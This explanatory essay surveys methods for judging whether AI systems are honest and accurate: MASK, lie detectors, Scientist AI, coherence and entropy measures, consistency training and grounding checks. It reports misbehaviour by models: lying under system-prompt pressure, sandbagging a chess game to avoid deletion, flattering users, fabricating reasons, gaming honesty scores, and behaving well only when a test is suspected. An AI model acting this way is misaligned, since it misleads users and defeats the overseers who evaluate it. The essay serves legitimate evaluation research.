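These models are now old, and scores have risen a lot. The best score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is about 96 percent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 95.4 percent for that model, 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

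These scores are the share of responses that were not lies, so they include evasions and cases where the model had no belief. Those make up about 25 to 35 percent of responses on the leaderboard, so a model with a score of 96 percent may have stated its belief plainly in only 61 to 71 percent of cases. Scale Labs points out that models whose beliefs are unclear get higher scores. A model could therefore improve its score by answering the neutral questions inconsistently, since it would then have no belief to contradict.

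Progress hasn't been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has since had a successor, reports that the model was less honest on MASK than the company's other models since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it to. Its private reasoning identified these claims as false, but it complied on the grounds that the request was "low-harm".

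It's debatable whether all of this is lying. Anthropic's honesty norms exempt persuasive writing that a user requests, and about a third of the leaderboard's examples ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to produce disinformation. Ren and colleagues include these cases because the text could mislead later readers, but the model's role is closer to writing on a user's behalf than to telling the user what it believes. A checker who wants to know whether users can trust what a chatbot tells them should look at those examples separately.

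MASK also depends on the model telling the truth when it isn't under pressure. A system that gave the same false answer with or without pressure, like the possible-world reporter, would get a perfect score. If the two answers differ, that is good evidence that belief doesn't explain the one given under pressure, but agreement between them doesn't show that belief explains either.

### Training models to recognise lies

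Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to train models to report their own lies. Working partly through an Anthropic fellowship programme, they collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of models in 12 settings. Some settings came from MASK. In others, the pressure was less direct:

- A chess-playing model learns that its operators will delete it if its rating rises above a limit, then picks a worse move and defends it.
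- A prompt's examples always mark the right answer with a star. The model then picks a starred wrong answer to a new question and justifies it without mentioning the star.
- A user gives a mistaken opinion, and the model drops its own answer to agree.

A response was a candidate lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and background information. This review changed about 25 percent of the labels, so even people who know the full setup have trouble separating lies from confusion. How often a model lied depended more on the situation than on its size. Every model tested lied in more than 76 percent of cases where it had a reason to hide an ability, but in less than about 32 percent of cases that invited it to flatter.

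In the main experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained models from the Gemma 3 family to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truthful response, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. On new types, the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models without the training.

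A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and that asking about someone else gets around this problem.

Training detectors in one setting helped them in others that looked similar. Examples of models denying one kind of ability helped detectors recognise deliberately bad chess, but examples of factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, all of which would mean that some of the supposed lies had a different explanation.

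In the star example, the model may not have access to whatever produced its choice when it writes its justification, so it makes up a plausible reason without concealing anything. In the flattery cases, an unsure model may change its answer as a reflex to the user's phrasing. A model playing a role may temporarily have different beliefs. In one MASK scenario, the model is a media specialist for a drug company that recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and its manager wants it to talk about a packaging defect instead. If the role changes what the model believes about the recall, its answer to a customer is false but not a lie.

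These explanations are speculative, since Hopkins and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal computations. The study also tested only one training method, and others might transfer better. Its experiments with larger models such as Qwen3-235B were inconclusive, partly because those models already did well without training. But the star example is a good reason not to rely on a system's own account of why it said something. A model can sincerely give the wrong reason, and tracing its internal computation might reveal the star's influence when questioning the model doesn't.

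### Dishonesty without a motive

People who lie usually want to gain or hide something. They remember what they have concealed, and they have often learned that concealment works. A chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next may have no such motive, memory or experience. It might say that it has finished a task when it hasn't, admit this as soon as the user objects, and make the same false claim an hour later. A person would be more likely to defend the claim or hide the evidence. So a false statement that looks like part of a deception may come from imitation or reflex rather than a plan.

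Such a statement wouldn't be honest even without a motive to deceive, because the system's beliefs still don't explain it. Without that motive, though, the system would probably make scattered false claims that contradict one another, which coherence tests are good at finding. A system that wanted to deceive people would have a reason to keep its story consistent across many conversations, so a coherence test would be a poor way to catch it.

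This argument is weaker for agents that work on one task for days, keep private notes and get rewards for results, because they have more in common with a human liar. Mythos 5.1's behaviour on MASK is somewhere in between, since it knowingly wrote false claims but only to follow instructions.

### A system that treats claims as evidence

MASK and the lie detectors test systems after training. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a system that never acquires a reason to output anything except its best estimate. Bengio and others proposed this "Scientist AI" in 2025, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the mathematics. The system would treat what people write as something to explain, much as Lipton's hearer treats testimony.

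Ordinary language models train on raw text, but the Scientist AI's developers would first convert the text into records of who said what. A false claim from the Flat Earth Society's website would become a true record, "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it's true that a particular person said it. They would enter only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements as plain facts.

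The facts behind people's claims are unknowns for the system to infer. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the training has to include "x is true" as a possible part of the explanation. Suppose the railway's website gives the last train as 23:10 and a forum post gives 23:42. Assume that one of them is right, that both times start out equally likely, and that the website is right 95 percent of the time and the forum 60 percent, independently of each other. The probability that the last train leaves at 23:10 is then

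(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.38 / 0.41 ≈ 0.93.

The two claims contradict each other, but one coherent state of the world explains both records. In that state, the train leaves at 23:10 and the forum post is wrong.

The central component, the Predictor, makes such estimates for any statement. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. Its target is a probability distribution over joint truth assignments, which act as states of the world. The distribution starts from a prior P₀, which favours simpler causal models, and takes account of the dataset Dₙ by Bayes' theorem:

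Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here y is the statement and x is the context. The target is coherent by definition, but the Predictor only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution, so a checker would still have a reason to look for Dutch books against it.

For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses that might help. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, it might propose a sketch of a proof. Suppose the Predictor gives the sketch a 0.8 probability of being sound, and gives the conjecture a probability of 0.99 if the sketch is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. The combined answer is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.89. The system can show users the sketch along with the number. The Explainer can still propose a poor set of hypotheses, since always including "x is true"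 guarantees only one of them.

Finally, ordinary software decides whether to release the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. Before releasing this number, the software queries the Predictor for the chance of serious harm if the user sees it, compared with the chance if they don't. The Predictor estimates a 30 percent chance of harm, so the software returns "noprediction" instead. LawZero expects the system to resist some familiar tricks, because it would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words, but says this needs more study.

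### Honesty as indifference to consequences

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers must depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on a preference about what happens after someone reads them. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example if it had too little data or computing power.

Like the causal definition of honesty, this one depends on why the system gave an answer. It excludes lying and flattery, which are chosen for their effect on the listener, and allows honest error. But it doesn't need a separate test for belief, because the estimate serves that purpose.

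To get such a Predictor, developers would have to follow a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, which means that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes the prediction come true by playing badly. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts after people had acted on them could learn to do something similar. The Predictor therefore trains on a fixed dataset, and developers can't choose between versions based on what happens after release. They can record those events, but can use them only in a later round of training.

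Standard chatbot training breaks this rule because a human rater's approval is an effect of the answer. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its answers if asked, but it wouldn't be rewarded for causing them.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause a specified serious harm even with the final safety check in place. They group all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the target distribution. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. The theorem states that

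P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the limit would be one in a million.

Almost everything therefore depends on whether C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require either many wrong safety estimates that support one another or a few very large errors. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

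The argument about R is convincing if errors are mostly independent. If a harmful plan had to get past 30 safety checks and each failed independently one time in ten, all 30 would fail once in 10³⁰ attempts. But errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that misunderstood one fact about a toxin might get all 30 estimates wrong, even if it had no hidden goal.

The theorem also measures danger by the target distribution, not by what would actually happen. If the dataset contains too little information about a hazard, even a perfect Predictor could underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues exclude this problem from the guarantee, along with deliberate misuse, manipulated data, interacting Predictors, and agents built on top of a Predictor.

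Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the software that converts text into records, but give no algorithm for it. Separating facts from claims is also difficult. LawZero's example of a factual statement is that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. Unless the software reads the thermometers itself, it gets this figure from someone's report, and it has to determine which reports to treat as measurements. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so developers couldn't adapt a current chatbot.

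### Whether the inferred facts have their intended meaning

Labelling an unknown "x is true" doesn't ensure that the system will use it to represent whether x is true. Training favours whatever use of the unknown best explains the records. For example, doctors once commonly wrote in textbooks that stress causes stomach ulcers, though most ulcers come from bacteria or certain painkillers. An unknown that stood for "doctors accept this" would explain those textbooks at least as well as one that stood for "this is true". A user who asked about ulcers would then be given the medical consensus labelled as fact, which is the same answer the human simulator would give.

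Bengio and colleagues agree that wording alone doesn't determine meaning, but they reply that a real fact can explain many different kinds of record. The bacteria explain laboratory results and recoveries after antibiotics as well as what doctors later wrote, so a system that favors compact explanations should use the fact rather than a separate explanation for each record. They also expect that a system that learns to distinguish facts from claims where measurements exist will apply that distinction to other subjects, because language reuses the same words and structures. They present both points as assumptions that need testing.

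The first assumption is most plausible where measurements are plentiful, and least plausible for questions such as what a politician privately intended, where almost all the evidence is what people said. The failure of probes on negated sentences is a reason for caution about the second assumption, because those probes also learned something that matched the truth only in the examples they had seen.

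The Explainer may help, because its hypotheses feed into the final estimate, so an explanation that was only for show and made predictions worse would count against the Predictor in training. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Predictor might contain information that it can't express as statements, and that information would never appear in the Explainer's hypotheses.

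Developers could test whether the inferred facts have their intended meaning by choosing a subject on which popular writing is often wrong, leaving every direct measurement about it out of the dataset, and then asking the Predictor about it. If the Predictor's estimates followed the popular claims even when the remaining evidence pointed to the omitted measurements, "x is true" would mean something closer to "people say x".

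## Testing coherence without an answer key

That experiment would need a subject on which the developers already knew the truth. Coherence tests don't, so they are most attractive for questions that nobody can answer yet. They usually have four steps:

1. Collect a system's answers to several related questions.
2. State the relation that should hold between the answers.
3. Look for answers that violate it.
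4. Turn the violations into a score.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the second and third steps as one rule. R is a relation between questions, and S is the relation it requires between their answers. A group of answers scores −1 if R holds and S doesn't, and 0 otherwise. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to confirm that the flavouring MSG is safe, another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and it says yes to both. Here R is "the users ask the same question but reveal different opinions" and S is "the answers mean the same thing". The pair scores −1, even if the checker knows nothing about MSG. Either conversation read alone would give no reason to suspect flattery.

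Software testers often don't know the right output either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) point out in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that testers call this the oracle problem. One way around it is to test relations between outputs. A tester who doesn't know how far apart two points on a map are can still check that a program gives the same straight-line distance in both directions.

Many researchers also want to use the absence of violations as a sign that an answer is right, which needs separate evidence.

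### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, looked for such evidence with a measure called cross-contextual consistency, or C3, which they compare to cross-examination. If a model's answer reflects knowledge, the answer should stay the same when an irrelevant remark comes before the question. In one example, a sentence about tourists visiting an ancient castle precedes a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

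Wu and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of possible worlds, or views of the world, each with a probability. The probability that a prompt entails a response is 1 minus the total probability of the worlds in which the prompt is true and the response is false. Nobody can list these worlds or measure their probabilities, so Wu and colleagues treat each context as a sample from them and measure how much the model's answers change between contexts. Because the worlds are the model's own views, agreement across them indicates how confident the model is in an answer, which can be false even when confidence is high.

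The formula is

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′).

P is the distribution of the model's answers to the plain question, P′ is the distribution when various irrelevant sentences come first, and D is a distance between 0 and 1. Suppose a chatbot asked the plain question says the last train leaves at 23:10 in 80 percent of its answers and 23:42 in the rest, but splits evenly when irrelevant sentences come first. One simple distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. That share is 30 percent, so D is 0.3 and C3 is 0.7. Wu and colleagues mainly used a more flexible distance, maximum mean discrepancy, which can also account for how similar two answers are.

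They tested 16 models on six benchmarks, collecting 30 answers to each plain question and 30 to the question with added sentences. They compared C3 with self-consistency, which measures how often a model repeats an answer when it gets the same prompt. The table gives the AUROC of each measure, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

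| Benchmark | What it tests | C3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic problems in words | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| FActScore | Facts in long answers | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

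Both measures did much better than asking the models how confident they were, which scored between 0.49 and 0.54. C3 did best on every benchmark, but mostly by a small margin. On statistics, neither measure was much better than guessing. C3 also needs two sets of answers, while self-consistency needs one.

The difference on SimpleQA was larger for calibration. The average gap between a measure's score and the models' accuracy was 0.166 for C3 and 0.393 for self-consistency. C3 probably does better because a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to one prompt may give a different answer when the prompt changes.

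The formula gives a perfect score to a model that guesses at random, because the model produces the same distribution with or without the extra sentence. Self-consistency would correctly give those guesses a low score.

Wu and colleagues also compared each question's average C3 with the models' average accuracy on it. Answers to some questions were accurate but unstable, which may mean that models had memorised them. Answers to others were stable but wrong. The statistics benchmark had a significant cluster of these questions, which helps explain its low score in the table.

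### Semantic entropy

An older measure, semantic entropy, counts how many different meanings a model's answers have. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version that needs only the text of the answers. The checker samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other, so that "23:10" and "ten past eleven at night" count as one answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

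H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Suppose six of ten answers give 23:10, three give 23:42 and one gives 22:50. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they were all different. A high value suggests that the model is making up its answers.

According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that semantic entropy can detect confabulations, which are hallucinations where a model gives arbitrary wrong answers that tend to change between attempts.

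Recent comparisons have been less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a single answer are under the model, scored between 0.67 and 0.76 and did better on all four models. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similar figure for semantic entropy, 0.595, though it promotes a rival method.

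Li and colleagues sampled only five answers per question, which gives a coarse estimate of entropy. But perplexity can be computed from a single answer, so a checker who can see a model's token probabilities has little reason to start with semantic entropy.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, identify one cause of the weak results. They sampled 15 further answers to each question a model had got wrong, then separated the errors the model repeated every time from those that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones.

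A score below 0.5 means that the measure tends to rank errors as more reliable than right answers. This can happen because an error that a model always repeats has an entropy of about 0, while a right answer that it gives only most of the time has a higher entropy.

Larger models made far fewer varying errors on science questions than smaller models, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. As models improve, repeated errors could become a larger share of their mistakes. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters and are now old, so this trend may not have continued.

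### When agreement is evidence of truth

Many philosophers who reject the coherence theory of truth still think coherence is an indication of truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes. How good an indication it is depends on why the statements agree.

Suppose two sources answer a yes-or-no question, both answers start out equally likely, and each source is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is

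0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

If the second source copies the first, they always agree, and the probability stays at 0.70.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose there are ten equally likely answers, and two independent sources are each right 70% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. The probability that both give the same wrong answer is 0.3 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.01, and the probability that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.49 / 0.50, or 0.98. Similarly, two strangers who independently name the same departure time for a late train are more convincing than two who only say that there is one.

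Even partial dependence removes most of this benefit. If the second source copies the first half the time, an answer they agree on, out of ten possible answers, has only a 0.79 probability of being correct. If the sources are independent but all wrong sources give the same wrong answer, perhaps from an old timetable, the probability returns to 0.84.

Each source must also be somewhat reliable. If both guess at random among the ten answers, an answer they agree on still has a one in ten chance of being correct.

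### Why no measure of coherence always tracks truth

Statements can also support one another without being identical, as the clues in a detective story do. Philosophers have proposed several numerical measures of how well a set of statements fits together. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no such measure can guarantee that a more coherent set is more probable, even if independent, equally reliable sources report both sets and the sets were equally probable beforehand.

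In an invented example, sets A and B each contain three statements, and each set has a 10 percent chance of being entirely true before any source reports. Each statement has its own source, which reports it 80 percent of the time if it's true and less often if it's false.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that all three are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly two are true | 30% | 10% |
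| Exactly one is true | 0% | 80% |
| None is true | 60% | 0% |
| Chance that all are true after three reports, if sources report false statements 8% of the time | 77% | 85% |
| The same, if sources report false statements 40% of the time | 31% | 29% |

The last two rows come from Bayes' theorem. Let a₀ to a₃ be the chances that none, one, two or all three of the statements are false, and let x be the chance of reporting a false statement divided by the chance of reporting a true one. After three reports, the probability that every statement is true is

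a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Set B is more probable when the sources are good and x is 0.1, but set A is more probable when they are poor and x is 0.5. A measure of coherence depends only on the statements, so it must rank the two sets the same way in both cases. Whichever set it ranks first, the ranking will be wrong in one case.

Erik Olsson proved a similar result in a different way. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) groups these results with one by Michael Huemer as "the impossibility theorems". Philosophers have usually taken them to show that agreement between reports can add evidence for a claim only if each report provides some on its own, as with the two guessers. Poston's paper is about the limits of such conclusions.

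Under the theorems, coherence can be a useful sign of truth much of the time, but a checker can't interpret a coherence score without knowing something about how reliable and how independent the answers are.

### How independent a model's answers are

Repeated answers from one model are independent only as random draws from the same distribution, and anything the model learned wrongly affects all of them. Asking more often only gives a better estimate of that distribution. If a model gives a wrong departure time with 95 percent probability, a thousand answers will show that it usually gives that time, but not whether the time is correct.

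C3 varies the wording around the question, which removes one common cause of error. Asking a different model can remove others. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time, Llama3.1-70B also consistently made that error on 9.6 percent.

That is low enough to make a second model useful, but it doesn't show that the models' errors are independent. Two models that erred independently would seldom give the same wrong answer to an open question. Mancoridis and Hitzig also cite studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes.

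Tan and colleagues built a better detector of repeated errors by adding a second model and combining probes that read both models' internal states. This raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama3.1-8B on science questions, and it helped with all four models on both sets of questions. But the probes are trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so this method needs an answer key.

A model is a particularly poor second source for checking its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then fail to choose that option when answering it. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, then denied that the line had all of them.

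They then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for medical knowledge. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake.

This seems to conflict with C3, where stable answers were more often right. But Wu and colleagues measured whether answers stay the same in different contexts, while Mancoridis and Hitzig measured whether a model approves of what it wrote. A model that approves of nearly everything would score well on many of their tests but miss its own omissions. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. The link also weakened substantially when they left out the test of whether a model endorses an answer backed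 by incomplete reasoning.

With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

### The case for training on consistency

Developers can also train a model to be consistent. Pres and colleagues argue that they should because standard training never compares a model's answers with one another, which is much the same reason Dragonevskiy gives. Pres and colleagues blame this omission for flattery, sensitivity to wording and failures to apply new facts. A developer could add the score for R and S to the usual training objective or use it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

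They also want models to describe themselves consistently. If a model says that it would refuse one request and grant another, a developer can send it both and check whether it does.

Pres and colleagues discuss the objection that someone has to specify the relations, which may be as hard as specifying good answers. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the judging. They would combine consistency with rewards for being helpful and specific, because a model could otherwise avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says almost nothing. They accept that strict consistency might harm tasks that need flexibility, but leave open how often it would.

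Their most serious worry is that a model under pressure to be consistent everywhere might develop a stable picture of itself, including when people are testing it. If its goals were bad, this could help it appear well behaved. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report an intention to deceive, and that a wide range of checks would make deception harder to keep up.

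This reply works only if the checks cover situations in which the model would misbehave. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and says that it always behaves well, is consistent across everything the developers see. Pres and colleagues themselves say that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty.

### Training without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used coherence in place of correct answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a model that has only learned to predict text and a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. It works as follows:

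1. Label eight claims true or false at random.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the other labels.
3. Fix contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true.
4. Keep the new label if it improves the overall score. If it doesn't, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The score is

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

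where α sets the balance between the two terms. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each label when it sees all the others. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model on these labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of models trained on other labels. The last column gives the accuracy of an older method, contrast-consistent search, which looks inside a model for a pattern that takes opposite values for a claim and its negation.

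| Task | ICM labels | Other labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from individual people) | 53.0% |

In a larger test, researchers trained two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one on ICM labels and one on the human labels Anthropic used in production. The assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained on ICM labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

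Most of the information in these results came from the model's estimates of which labels belong together, and logical consistency contributed less than the word "coherence" suggests. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. But the check was essential on Alpaca, because without it the method almost always gave every example the same label.

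*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this works. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on those before it. The most coherent set is then the one with the shortest description in a code based on the model's probabilities.

They prove that the worst-case guarantee on accuracy is best when those probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. A model trained on vast amounts of text is the closest approximation available in practice. The method's supervision therefore comes from what the model learned from people's writing, so it should do badly where that writing is a poor guide.

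Wen and colleagues built a task of that kind. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't give the model this rule. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun.

A subtler failure occurs when the labels follow a real concept other than the one the developers want. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave maths problems a note in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

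The methods were also roughly as confident on political opinions, which have no correct label, as on maths. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM, but they included a substitute that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they had no correct labels to check against.

### What happens to the test after training

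A coherence test works partly because nobody has trained the model to pass it. A model that doesn't know an answer tends to guess, and its guesses vary. Training it to pass the test can make those guesses consistent without adding any knowledge.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest. On average, it gets 70 right on its first attempt. If a checker asks every question twice, the model repeats its answer on about 70 questions, and an average of 62.5 of those answers are right. A repeated answer is therefore right about 89 percent of the time.

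Now suppose a developer trains the model to give the same answer every time, and the model does this by repeating its first guess to each question. It still gets 70 of the 100 questions right, but it now repeats all 100 answers, so a repeated answer is right only 70 percent of the time.

Real training could do better than this, as the ICM results show, or worse. Some models in Dragonevskiy's experiments avoided a betting penalty by giving every statement a credence of 0.5. The consistency score could rise after training in either case.

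Developers can find out which has happened by measuring again, on questions with known answers, how often the trained model's consistent answers are right. They can also leave some relations out of training and test the model on those. For instance, they could train a model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question, then test whether its answers about three people's ages form a possible order. Failure would suggest that the model had learned to match its answers across wordings without forming a more coherent picture of the facts.

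## Checking outputs against documents

Coherence tests compare a system's answers only with one another, so they can't detect a mistake that the system makes consistently. Many developers instead check that every claim in an output follows from specified documents, such as a contract the user uploaded or the pages a search returned. This requirement is called grounding.

The original requirement allows any coherent hypothesis, but grounding fixes the hypothesis in advance as the content of the documents. A grounded output also meets the original requirement whenever the documents are coherent with one another and with the background knowledge, but it may fail if the documents contradict one another.

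### From an answer to a score

A typical checker works in four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, and rewrite each so that it makes sense by itself.
2. Find the passage that should support each claim, either by following the answer's citation or by searching the documents.
3. Judge whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Report the share of claims that the passages entail, or reject the whole answer if any claim lacks support.

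Suppose a chatbot's only document is a page from a station's website. The chatbot writes that the last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10 from platform 4 and has a buffet car, and that the ticket office closes at 20:00. Both times match the page, but the page is wrong about the ticket office, which closes at 18:00. The page doesn't mention the platform or a buffet car. The train does leave from platform 4, but it has no buffet car.

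| Claim | Is it true? | Is it on the page? | Grounding | The requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last train leaves at 23:10 | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| It leaves from platform 4 | Yes | No | Fail | Pass |
| The ticket office closes at 20:00 | No | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| The train has a buffet car | No | No | Fail | Pass |

Two of the answer's four claims are grounded in the documents, so it scores 50 percent for grounding. Two are true, but not the same two. All four meet the requirement, because they could all be true together in a coherent world. A grounding check rejects the invented buffet car but also the correct platform. Neither rule rejects the wrong closing time.

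Whether losing the platform matters depends on the user. A lawyer who wants a summary of a contract doesn't want the system to add anything, even if it's true, but a passenger with two minutes to spare would like to know the platform.

### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A sentence s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". Any details missing from the sentence must first be filled in from context. In one example, a system says "he was 25 years old", which in context means that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports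 this, although it never states his age.

The listener can also use background knowledge, so whether a claim is grounded depends on what that knowledge includes, and the same is true of whether an output meets the requirement. Another example gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. These support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if the listener knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

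The phrase "according to" means the test doesn't check whether the source is reliable, so the wrong closing time passes. Rashkin and colleagues intended this and suggested measuring source quality separately. The test also doesn't check whether the passage influenced the answer, so a system could write the answer first and look for citations afterwards.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the percentage of facts in AI-generated biographies that Wikipedia supports. It splits the biographies into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human annotators gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5 percent. PerplexityAI's citations did not show which sentences to trust, since it gave them for 36.0 percent of supported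 sentences and 37.6 percent of unsupported ones.

These systems are long obsolete, but how the study checked its automatic judge is still instructive. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues had language models do it, and the best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. But a judge can get the total nearly right while being wrong about many individual facts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that labelled facts at random would give a score of about 50 percent, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's human score.

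### The FACTS benchmarks

Google DeepMind (2024) released FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 examples. Each combines a document with a request and an instruction to use only that document. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Since a vague answer could easily pass this test, the judges also reject answers that don't address the request, such as a summary of a wind energy report that says only that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

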